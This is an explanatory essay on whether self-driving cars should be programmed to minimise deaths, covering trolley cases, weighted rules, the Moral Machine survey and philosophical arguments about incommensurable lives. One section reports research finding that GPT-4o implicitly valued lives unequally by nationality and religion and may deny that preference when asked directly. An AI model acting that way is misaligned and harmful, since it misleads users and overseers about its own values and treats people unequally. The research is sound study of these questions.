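# Incommensurable lives and fatality-minimising rules for self-driving cars

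## The choice a crash program makes and the rule of fewest deaths

Since about 2014, philosophers have argued over what a self-driving car's software should do when the car cannot avoid hitting somebody. One answer is the fewest-deaths rule, under which the car takes the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people, counting each person as one. Many writers call it the fewest-casualties rule, though casualties strictly include the injured.

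The rule of fewest deaths seems like common sense to many people. Critics object that it treats human lives as comparable when they have no common measure, when people judge their worth differently, or when nobody may trade one person for another. These are separate objections, and a reply to one may not answer the others. Assessing them requires knowing exactly what the rule does.

### Collisions that no manoeuvre avoids

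In an unavoidable collision, every manoeuvre open to the vehicle harms, or is likely to harm, at least one person. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary example. A self-driving car is travelling on a two-way road near pedestrians when an oncoming human-driven car swerves into its lane. The self-driving car brakes but has too little room to stop. If it holds its course, it hits the oncoming car head-on. If it swerves across the road, it may hit a second oncoming car whose occupants did nothing to cause the danger, and if it swerves towards the pavement, it may hit a pedestrian. Braking hard is right in every case, but it does not determine who will be in the car's path.

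Such situations are rare, and better software makes them rarer but will probably not eliminate them. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains that this is because the cars are heavy, move fast, and share the road with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers whom nobody can fully predict. Nyholm compares leaving crashes out of the programming to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was supposedly unsinkable.

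Self-driving cars have already killed people, but not every fatal crash involves a choice between victims. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck that its sensors failed to detect, and the man riding in the Tesla died. That kind of failure calls for better sensors. The dispute about the fewest-deaths rule concerns only cases where the car has detected everyone but cannot avoid hitting someone.

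The public can now ride in driverless cars in many cities. Waymo offered fully autonomous public rides in 14 US cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and had logged more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Driverless taxis had also begun commercial service in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen by late 2025, while London's first self-driving taxis still carry a human ready to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

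### A reflex and a program

A human driver in the situation that Robinson and colleagues describe has perhaps a second to react. The response is closer to a flinch than a decision, and most people would judge it leniently for that reason. Robinson and colleagues point out that a self-driving car replaces this reaction with a choice made over a much longer time. Engineers can discuss the case for months, run it in simulation, consult lawyers and change their minds, so they cannot later plead that they had no time to think.

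Human reactions are often too slow for handing back control to help, as Nyholm notes, and a taxi with nobody at the wheel has no one to hand control to. The makers could have the car brake in its lane whatever is in the way, but Robinson and colleagues observe that braking alone is itself a policy. It needs a defence like any other, and it is harder to defend when a child is standing in the lane and the alternative is to swerve into a wall. Modern driving software learns much of its behaviour from data, but this does little to remove the choice, because a car that has learned one response could have learned another, and its makers can test how it responds before they release it.

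A driver's reflex also settles only one crash, while a program settles every crash of the same kind for every car that runs it. Programmers write it before they know who will be in the road. Philosophers had noticed this long before self-driving cars existed. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a self-driving ambulance that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Its makers had to program it in advance either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so.

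On Nyholm's account, the choice of program is a moral one because the car has more than one option and different options put different people at risk. Some writers would let each car's owner or user choose, for instance with an adjustable "ethical knob", while others want the same setting in every car. They disagree about who should choose. The fewest-deaths rule is one candidate for what to choose, and someone could defend it as a setting for all cars or for their own.

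### Ana and the five

The rule is easier to examine in a simplified case, the Ana case. The brakes fail on a self-driving car with nobody inside. Five people stand ahead of it, and Ana stands alone to the left. The car can only go straight or turn left, and anyone it hits will die. In a variant, one man, Ben, stands ahead in place of the five.

The case descends from one in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot took it as plain that the driver should steer towards the one workman. She was puzzled by a second case with the same numbers. Rioters will kill five hostages unless a culprit is found for some crime. The judge does not know who committed it,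 but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled at the idea. Yet in both cases one person dies and five live, so the numbers alone cannot explain why people judge them differently.

Foot explains the difference between the two cases by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The tram driver has a negative duty to the five and to the one. Since he cannot keep both, he should "do the least injury he can". The judge would have to injure one man to help five others, and in general the duty to help is less strict than the duty not to injure. Foot, whose paper started the whole discussion, therefore endorses the smaller number of deaths for someone steering a vehicle, but does not give a general licence to kill one person whenever that would save five.

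The car in the Ana case seems to be like the tram driver, since it runs somebody over whichever way it goes. But in the best-known later version of the story, which Nyholm retells, a bystander at a switch replaces the driver, and a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Someone who sees the brake failure as a misfortune already under way, and the left turn as the program's own act, will place the program in the bystander's position and find killing Ana harder to justify. Foot's verdict on the driver would need further argument to apply on that reading.

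The Ana case is artificial in well-known ways. Nyholm lists three complaints about using trolley cases as a guide to real crashes: they exclude all but a few considerations, they set aside moral and legal responsibility, and they assume that everyone knows for certain what each option will bring about. Foot herself remarked that, in real life, the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and cling on as the tram went by. These objections apply to the Ana case too, but its simplicity is useful for asking whether lives can be compared, because it leaves very little else to disagree about.

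### The rule as a procedure

Written out for a machine, the fewest-deaths rule has three steps.

1. List the manoeuvres open to the car.
2. For each manoeuvre, count the people who would die.
3. Take the manoeuvre with the lowest count.

In the Ana case, going straight kills five people and going left kills one, so the car goes left and kills Ana. The rule counts people inside the car the same as people outside it. In one of Nyholm's examples, a car with five passengers is heading for a heavy obstacle and can save them only by swerving on to the pavement, where it would kill one pedestrian. Under the fewest-deaths rule, it swerves. In his other example, the car has one passenger and swerving would kill five pedestrians, so it stays on course and the passenger dies.

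In the variant with Ben, the counts are equal at one each, so the third step does not select a manoeuvre. The programmer has to add an instruction that does not follow from the rule itself. The car might keep to its lane, which means hitting Ben, or the software might draw a random number, which gives Ana and Ben an even chance each.

Other harm-minimising rules give some people's deaths more weight than others', for example by age. Call these person-weighted rules. To state them, give each person $i$ a weight $w_i$, and let $d_i(m)$ be 1 if person $i$ dies under manoeuvre $m$ and 0 if not. The car then takes the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

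$$H(m) = \sum_i w_i \, d_i(m).$$

The fewest-deaths rule is the special case in which every weight is 1. The sum is then just the number of deaths.

Suppose each of the five has weight 1. If Ana has weight 3, going left scores 3 and going straight on scores 5, so the car still goes left. If Ana has weight 6, going left scores 6, so the car drives into the five. The choice between Ana and Ben is far more sensitive to the weights. If Ben has weight 1 and Ana has weight 1.01, the difference of 0.01 is enough to make the car hit Ben instead of Ana.

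The choice depends only on how large the weights are relative to one another, so the weight given to every life need not be 1. Setting every weight to 7, or to ten million, multiplies each total by the same factor and leaves the order of the totals unchanged. A programmer who installs the fewest-deaths rule therefore never has to state how much a life is worth, in money or in anything else.

### Ranking, measuring and adding

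Critics who object that a crash program "compares lives" may have in mind any of three assumptions, which the formula helps distinguish. The first is that people can be ranked, so that one person's death is worse than another's. The second is that the values of their lives can be measured in one unit, so that it makes sense to ask how much worse. The third is that lives can be added, so that the deaths of several people make up a total to weigh against the death of one. Philosophers call this third step aggregation, which means adding up the harms or benefits to different people and choosing according to the total.

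Two things are incommensurable when their values cannot be measured in a common unit. They are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, as in Joseph Raz's stock example of the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The idea of incommensurability began in geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recounts that the ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not state exactly how much longer. Things can therefore be incommensurable and still comparable, although incomparable things cannot share a scale. Usage varies, and a 2025 revision of the same entry uses "incommensurable" for what is called "incomparable" here.

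The Ana case and its variant show the same gap between ranking and measuring. To choose between Ana and Ben, a person-weighted rule requires only a ranking of their weights. When the five take Ben's place, ranking Ana above each of them is not enough. The choice depends on whether her weight is more or less than their combined weight, which requires measuring the weights and adding them. A person-weighted rule that covers the whole range of crashes therefore relies on ranking, measuring and adding.

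The fewest-deaths rule relies on much less. It ranks nobody, since it counts Ana, Ben and each of the five in the same way. It also does not seem to measure the value of anyone's life. It counts people, and one can count things without valuing them. For example, after a fire, a museum can report that it lost five paintings in one room and one in another without having any of them appraised.

In the museum example, the number of paintings burned doesn't settle which loss was worse, because the single painting may have been a Rembrandt. The fewest-deaths rule always treats more deaths as the worse loss, and this needs a justification. One justification is that each life has a value, that all these values are equal, and that five lives therefore have five times the value of one. On this reading, the 1 in the formula is a quantity of value, so the rule does need a common unit after all. The other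 justification is that each person has the same claim that the car should not kill them, so each counts once. On this reading, the 1 is a mark in a tally, and no one has measured the value of a life. Because both readings produce the same manoeuvre in every possible crash, two manufacturers could install identical code and disagree about why it is right, and nobody could tell from inspecting the program whether it treats lives as commensurable.

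Both readings still seem to require adding deaths together, though the rule could do without it in some cases. If going left would kill Ana, and going straight on would kill both Ana and Ben, then going straight on is worse for Ben and better for no one. The car should go left, and no sum is needed to see this. The Ana case is different because going left is better for the five and going straight on is better for Ana. Each of the five stands to lose a life, as she does, and none of them loses more than she does. Their deaths are a larger loss than hers only when they are added together.

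## Giving some people's lives more weight than others'

In the Ana case, the program considers only how many people stand in each direction. Someone who favours a person-weighted rule wants it to consider facts about those people too. Ana may be ten years old and the five in their eighties, or one of the five may be raising three children alone. On this view, the program ignores information that most people would think important.

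### The case for weights

The best-known argument is based on what death takes away. Suppose that Ana is ten and can expect 70 more years of life, while each of the five can expect nine. Killing Ana would take away 70 years and killing the five would take away 45, so a program that minimised lost years would drive into the five. Some evidence suggests that the public thinks this way about road safety. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, describe a large survey by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson, who asked people to spend a given budget on one of two safety measures that differed in how many people they would save and how old those people were. The number of life-years saved explained the answers better than the number of lives saved.

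Another argument for giving some people's lives more weight is that others depend on them. A parent's death also harms their children, and a program that counts only the people in the road ignores that harm. This argument does not assume that parents are worth more than other people, only that more people suffer when a parent dies. Its weakness is practical, since a car's cameras cannot detect whether someone has dependants.

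Other defenders appeal to public acceptance. Self-driving cars can prevent deaths only if people are willing to use them and share the road with them, and a car that kills a child to save an old man may provoke an outcry that delays the adoption of self-driving cars in general.

Defenders also say that an explicit scale is more honest than the alternatives, because anyone can read the weights, object to them and demand a change, whereas nobody can inspect a driver's reflexes for prejudice. Few people object to a scale that gives a dog a lower value than a human being. A programmer would need to decide how much lower in a case described by Sütfeld and colleagues, where a car must either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. The engineer Noah Goodall has suggested using value-of-life scales as a fallback when a car's higher-level rules give no clear instruction.

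### Reading weights off drivers' choices

Life expectancy comes from actuarial tables, but most other weights have to come from people's judgements. One method is to observe people's choices and infer the values that would explain them. Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle appeared out of fog in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty, and the driver had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane. The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups.

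The researchers then fitted three statistical models to the choices. The most detailed gave a separate number to each of the 153 possible pairings, so that it could represent someone who preferred a goat to a boar, a boar to a deer and a deer to a goat. A simpler one gave each obstacle a single score, its "value of life". Leaving aside the driver's habits about lanes, it predicts the chance of sparing $A$ rather than $B$ from the difference between their scores:

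$$P(\text{spare } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

The simplest model gave one score to each category of obstacle, so every human being had the same value. In another model, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65.5% chance of surviving if the two stand in different lanes.

When drivers had four seconds to choose, the model with one score per obstacle predicted 91.6% of choices correctly, against 89.3% for the model with a number for every pair. A single scale was therefore enough to describe what drivers did, which supports value-of-life models. But the model that treated all single humans alike predicted 91.2%, with far fewer numbers to fit. Sütfeld and colleagues had expected differences between people, such as age, to be important, but rejected that hypothesis. The scale their data supported put people above animals, animals above objects, and groups above individuals,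 which is close to the fewest-deaths rule with animals added.

The study was too small to rule out modest differences between people. It had about six trials for each pairing at each speed. When drivers had four seconds to choose directly between a man and a woman, they hit the man four times out of five, even though his score was slightly higher. The researchers also left out three participants whose choices mostly went against the model's predictions, which makes the models look slightly more accurate. They pooled everyone's choices too, so the scores describe an average driver who may not resemble any particular one.

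Even perfect scores of this kind could not simply be used as weights in a person-weighted rule, because that rule adds weights together and these scores only predict choices between pairs. If 2 is subtracted from every score, the boy has 0.76 and the man 0.12. The predictions don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But two men outweigh the boy on the original scores, while six men do not on the new ones. A programmer could set the zero point arbitrarily, for example at the score of an empty lane, but would still have to assume that two men count for twice as much as one.

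Later work has mostly supported the use of simulated driving. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions of the same kind of dilemma. Participants found it easier to imagine themselves in the virtual reality version, but their choices about whom to spare differed only slightly.

### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine was a website that asked the public to judge crashes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a self-driving car that could stay on course or swerve, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers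 (a man, a woman and a boy).

The site varied nine things at once, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the others. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to survive than an elderly one. Respondents also showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

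Those figures measure how often people favoured one side, not how much more they cared about it, though they are often read as weights. If every visitor thought a child's life very slightly more important than an old man's, and chose accordingly whenever nothing else was at stake, the effect of age in those cases would be as large as if they all thought it a hundred times more important. So a programmer cannot work out from the 49 points how many old people it would take to outweigh one child.

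Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters. The Western one contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Even the preference for saving more people was stronger in cultures that emphasise the individual than in those that emphasise the group.

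Differences between individuals were smaller. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and splitting them by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. Men, for example, favoured sparing women over men, though less than women did. But the visitors had chosen to play, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. The researchers responded by pointing out that the answers tracked independent measures of culture, such as the World Values Survey, where the more a country resembled the United States, the more its visitors answered like Americans.

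### An algorithm that ranks claims

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) worked out how a car might use such preferences. In their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. A "moral profile" then sets how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

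Their sample ranking, which they drew up with the Moral Machine's Western results in mind, uses age and position on the road. From highest to lowest, the order is young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians, adult passengers. They also describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person outside it unless doing so puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless doing so puts someone of higher rank at severe risk.

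In their worked example, the car carries one young passenger and two adults. It can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The algorithm estimates how suddenly each collision would change the speed of the people involved, compares the result with thresholds for severe injury, and chooses as follows.

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
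| 7.5 metres per second | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

The names of the profiles don't reliably indicate what the car does. At the higher speed, both ways of sparing the pedestrian would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car runs the pedestrian down. The egoistic car hits the wall, because otherwise it would severely injure someone who ranks above its passengers. At the lower speed, both choices reverse.

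Ethical Valence Theory deliberately doesn't add up different people's claims, so it avoids the problem of turning survey results into sums. The Ana case shows a drawback of this approach. If Ana is ten and the five are adults under 65, she ranks first and they rank fifth in the sample ranking. With no passenger to protect, an altruistic car spares Ana and kills the five, and it would do the same if there were fifty of them. Where two groups both contain highly ranked people, the theory does count how many each contains, but no number of lower-ranked people can make up for one at the top.

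Evans and colleagues call their article a "what if" study and do not prescribe either profile. They also accept that the ranking is open to dispute. Some societies might rank the old above the young out of respect for their wisdom, and the same algorithm would then protect different people. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission had already ruled out any distinction by age. Applying that rule would leave little in the sample ranking except the distinction between pedestrians and passengers.

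### Whether people want cars to choose

Critics object that such weights depend on who is asked, where they are asked, and how the question is put. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made the last point in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). Visitors to the Moral Machine had to let one side die and could not answer that the car should ignore the difference between the two. When Bigman and Gray offered that answer as a third option, most people chose it for personal features such as age, sex and social status.

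Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside the critique. Their method has some merit, because a forced choice does not have to produce a preference. Visitors who thought age irrelevant could have gone by the number of people, always kept the car in its lane, or clicked at random. If they had all done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. A person may feel that a child's death is worse than an old man's and still not want a manufacturer to act on that feeling, just as a doctor may like one patient better than another and think it wrong to treat them differently. Bigman and Gray asked what the car's policy should be, which is closer to what someone writing a crash program needs to know. Their finding therefore weakens the claim that the public has a settled wish for weights, but it does not show that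 weights would be wrong.

The bioethicist John Harris objected to the whole experiment in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). As he reads the argument behind it, researchers find out what the public would prefer to happen, present this as popular acceptance of the preferences, treat that acceptance as moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris thinks that the argument fails at every step, and that a majority who would rather see a homeless man die than an executive have no authority to make the homeless man's death permissible.

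That is correct, and it is a serious problem for anyone who would copy weights from a survey into a car. But Awad and colleagues were more cautious in the original article. They wrote that policymakers need not follow the public's preferences, about children or anything else, or treat them as the primary arbiter of policy. In their view, policymakers should know about these preferences because they will have to explain themselves when a self-driving car kills a child. On this reading, the survey can be used to predict a political reaction but not to set the weights.

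### What language models' choices imply

Researchers have also put questions of this kind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody gives these models a table of weights for human lives, but their answers can imply one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly showed models two written outcomes and had them pick the one they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". As in the driving study, the researchers then looked for scores that would explain the choices. To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group $X$:

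$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $U_X(N)$ the score for saving them. From two such curves, one can calculate how many people in one group have the same score as a given number in another.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives, and one atheist life about the same as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. The scores hardly changed when they translated the questions, rephrased them or relabelled the options.

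The shape of the curve makes the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If $a$ is 0.2 for both groups, a gap of only 0.46 between their curves produces an exchange rate of ten to one, on a scale where scores for all kinds of outcomes run from roughly −3 to 3. The curve also implies that going from one life saved to two adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A model that chose this way would not give each American a fixed weight of a tenth, so its exchange rates could not serve as the weights in a person-weighted rule.

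Critics soon repeated Bigman and Gray's experiment on a language model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the countries Mazeika and colleagues had compared. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o's answers favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

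Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They noticed that models with no preference often pick "A" every time, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns such answers into a tie. The unequal ratings that GPT-4o gave when it had no neutral option are therefore unlikely to be mere noise. But the model's answer still depended on whether it had the option of treating the lives equally, as people's answers had.

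The setting also affects these choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on such choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The broad order of outcomes, with saving lives above receiving money, stayed almost the same across the five settings, but the exchange rates changed. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Models also differed in how consistently they ranked deaths averted and years of life added in different parts of the world. Between the two settings where the rankings differed most, the correlation was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.42 for a Qwen model, where 1 would mean an identical order.

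Different models also disagree on the order. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave its highest score in the religion category to saving 1,000 Christians, ahead of atheists, which is the reverse of GPT-4o's order. The study mainly tested whether such scores affect anything else a model does. The researchers compared the work models produced for outcomes they had scored high with their work for outcomes they had scored low, and found no clear difference in quality. More than half of the 8,400 blind comparisons ended in a tie.

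There is more agreement about numbers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models and found that their answers changed considerably with the wording. With misleading features of the original prompt removed, such as its request for personal advice, all four almost always chose to kill one person to save five. The drivers in the virtual-reality study also agreed more about choosing between a group and an individual than about which individuals to spare.

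None of these experiments involved a model that drives a car. Some driving systems now include parts built from language models, and Waymo has described one, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps its cars interpret unusual scenes. Such a part could in principle inherit preferences from the model it was built from. But a chatbot's answer to a question about Japanese and American lives is poor evidence of how a car would brake, especially since the chatbot's scores do not even predict how well it writes.

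### What disagreement about worth can prove

People can disagree about how much weight to give different lives because some of them are wrong, so a critic can't conclude from this variation alone that the worth of a life is subjective and that no program should assign it. In the nineteenth century, people disagreed bitterly about whether an enslaved person's life counted for as much as an owner's, and their disagreement was no reason to think that the question had no answer.

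People can also disagree because their circumstances differ. Visitors to the Moral Machine from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because these visitors see rules broken more often and violations punished less. Two people might answer differently for that reason and still agree about what a pedestrian's life is worth.

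If the same public favours the child when a question requires a choice, but favours equal treatment when the question allows it, then a programmer has no single public preference to follow. This weakens the argument from public acceptance but not the argument from lost years, which doesn't depend on polls. Someone who thinks that death is bad in proportion to the years it takes can say that the majority is mistaken. But they then have to explain why the choice should depend on years and not on dependants, and the people who would bear the consequences disagree about that too.

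So even if the weights exist, they are of no use to a manufacturer that cannot find out what they are. The problem is worst in one-against-one cases such as Ana and Ben's, where the slightest difference in weight decides who dies, because none of the methods above is precise enough to detect such small differences. Choosing at random would be more honest than relying on these methods, since measurement error would often determine who dies while the choice appeared to have a reason.

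Disagreement about unequal weights does not by itself support the fewest-deaths rule either. That rule gives everyone a weight of 1, which is also a view about how much people count, and someone who thinks a child should count for more rejects it.

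## The objection that lives have no common measure

The fewest-deaths rule gives everyone a weight of 1. Some critics object to assigning any weight, even an equal one, because they think nothing measures the value of one person's life against the value of another's. If they are right, a program that prefers one death to five relies on a comparison that nobody can make.

In a 2017 study of what the law on emergencies implies for self-driving cars, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguished three claims within this objection. On the conceptual reading, no objective standard for comparing lives exists, because the value of a life depends on subjective evaluation. On the epistemic reading, a standard may exist, but the people who have to decide lack the information, time or ability to apply it. On the normative reading, everyone has a right to life, and nobody may trade one person's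 right against another's. This last objection would stand even if the value of a life could be measured perfectly.

### A painting and a family Bible

The best-known illustration of the conceptual reading concerns property. One person owns a van Gogh, and another owns a Bible that has been in the same family for 350 years. If water is coming through a crack in the wall, the first owner could save the painting by stuffing the Bible into the crack. If it is pouring with rain, the second owner could protect the Bible with the canvas. The legal scholar George Christie (2006) asks whether either of them may do so in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. The second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lets people destroy someone else's property to save their own if this is reasonable and they pay for the damage. Christie objects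 that each owner could then claim the right to ruin the other's property, and the right would go to whoever seized the other's property first.

An auctioneer could price both objects, but the price would mean little to a family that cannot buy its Bible back. Christie also cites a decision of the Louisiana Supreme Court, which refused to let the owner of the more valuable property sacrifice somebody else's. A shed worth less than a warehouse may be all that its owner has, and the judges added that courts making such comparisons would also have to consider how well each owner could bear the loss.

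Santoni de Sio explained how someone might extend this reasoning to lives. The argument would be that all lives are different, no objective standard measures their value, and a death usually harms other people too. So nobody can establish in advance that any five lives are worth more than any one life, and programmers have no grounds for assuming that the five lives outweigh Ana's.

This step from objects to lives is weak. Differences alone don't prevent comparison. The philosopher Ruth Chang shows this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an example about artists. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that it is hard to say who was more creative. But Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, even though music differs as much from bad sculpture as from good. If nobody can compare five lives with one, the reason must be something other than the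 differences between lives.

The example of the painting and the Bible also compares one thing with one thing. Someone who can't choose between them may still be sure that losing a whole gallery would be worse than losing the Bible. As for the harm to other people, five deaths will normally leave more people bereaved than one.

Christie's conclusion doesn't really depend on measurement either. Christie denies that private individuals may destroy an innocent owner's property to save their own, even when one object is obviously worth far more. The objection is that allowing this would give private people the power to take property, which normally only the state has. This objection concerns who is entitled to decide, so it is closer to the normative reading. By contrast, the German civil code permits destroying someone's property when the threatened damage is out of all proportion to the damage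 done. A German court could apply that rule to a burning house and a garden fence even if it could not compare the van Gogh with the Bible.

### Ana, Ben and a broken wrist

A better argument for the conceptual reading starts from choices in which neither option seems better than the other. In Raz's example, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

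It can be tried on the variant of the Ana case in which the car must hit either Ana or Ben. Suppose that if it hits Ana, Ben survives but breaks his wrist as he jumps clear. The argument then has three premises:

1. Saving Ben with a broken wrist is neither better nor worse than saving Ana.
2. Saving Ben unhurt is better than saving him with a broken wrist.
3. Saving Ben unhurt is not better than saving Ana.

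Saving Ana and saving Ben with a broken wrist are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so saving Ben unharmed would be better than saving Ana.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Most people would be appalled if Ana died for the sake of Ben's wrist, but perhaps for a different reason. Someone could think it very slightly better for Ben to live unhurt than for Ana to live, but still think it unfair to choose who dies on the basis of a wrist injury. On that view, the car should draw lots because Ana and Ben have equal claims to be saved, and their lives could still have a common measure. The argument works better in Raz's example because careers have no claim to be chosen, so this explanation doesn't apply.

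The wrist makes no difference under the fewest-deaths rule, because only deaths count and there is one on each side. This makes sense if each 1 is only a mark in a tally. It is harder to explain for someone who thinks each 1 is a quantity of value. If saving Ana and saving Ben have equal quantities of value, then adding something good to one option should make that option more valuable than the other.

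Another doubt about the first premise is that one rescue may be better even though people can't tell which. Chang replies that in some cases we know enough to judge. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be strange to tell this person that one of the drinks does taste better to them. An appointments committee that has spent weeks reading two philosophers' work may also reasonably conclude that neither has shown more talent. But nobody has that kind of knowledge of the value of two strangers' lives, so the reply doesn't apply to Ana and Ben.

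Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Her example uses careers and dollars, but one can build a similar case with lives. Suppose that Ana will live another ten years if the car spares her. Now imagine a row of possible Bens, the first of whom would live one more minute, the second two minutes, and so on up to sixty years. Someone who thinks that length of life matters will say that saving Ana is better than saving the first Ben and worse than saving the last. But it is hard to believe that one extra minute could take Ben's rescue from worse than Ana's to better. If it can't, then the rescue of some Ben in the row is neither better nor worse than Ana's. Nor can it be exactly as good, because then half a minute less would make it worse and half a minute more would make it better, so a difference of one minute would take it from worse to better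 after all.

Someone who wants the car to minimise lost years will reply that a minute can make the difference, since ten years and a minute is longer than ten years. The argument therefore has force only for people who already doubt that the value of lives comes in such fine gradations. That probably includes most people, but not those who want the car to minimise lost years.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

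Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds for Ana and Ben, what has gone wrong with the comparison can be explained in different ways, some of which concede more to the critic than others. The table compares these explanations with the view that the only problem is ignorance.

| Explanation | Is one rescue better, or are they equally good? | Can the two be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | yes, but nobody knows which | yes |
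| Incomparability | no | no |
| Parity | no | yes, by a fourth relation |
| Vagueness | there is no definite answer | yes, but not sharply |

Raz explains this by saying that the two things are incomparable. Chang thinks this is too quick, because it assumes that two things can compare only by being better, worse or equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, being on a par. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, she imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly less gifted than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor, since he is clearly more creative. A tiny change in one respect surely can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

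*Parity and Comparability*, a critique of this argument, suggests that it begs the question, because anyone who accepts that tiny changes never produce incomparability has already left very little room for incomparability. Chang herself points out a more specific problem for lives. Her principle applies only where gains in one respect can be balanced against losses in another. Suppose that one person's well-being can't be balanced against another's, so that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. An outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is then incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second outcome better than the first, so a small change can make the difference between comparable and incomparable.

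The choice between Ana and Ben has that structure, since whatever one gains by being spared, the other loses. A critic who denies that different people's lives can be balanced can therefore accept parity between artists and reject it between lives. Chang's argument doesn't refute this critic, because it assumes the balancing that the critic denies.

The third explanation is that "better than" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others there is no definite answer, however carefully one counts their hairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a conservative view, which keeps to the three standard relations. One argument for it is that everyone already accepts that words can be vague, so there is no need for a mysterious new relation. The philosopher John Broome has gone further and argued that vagueness and incomparability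 cannot coexist, though others have found counterexamples to the principle his argument relies on.

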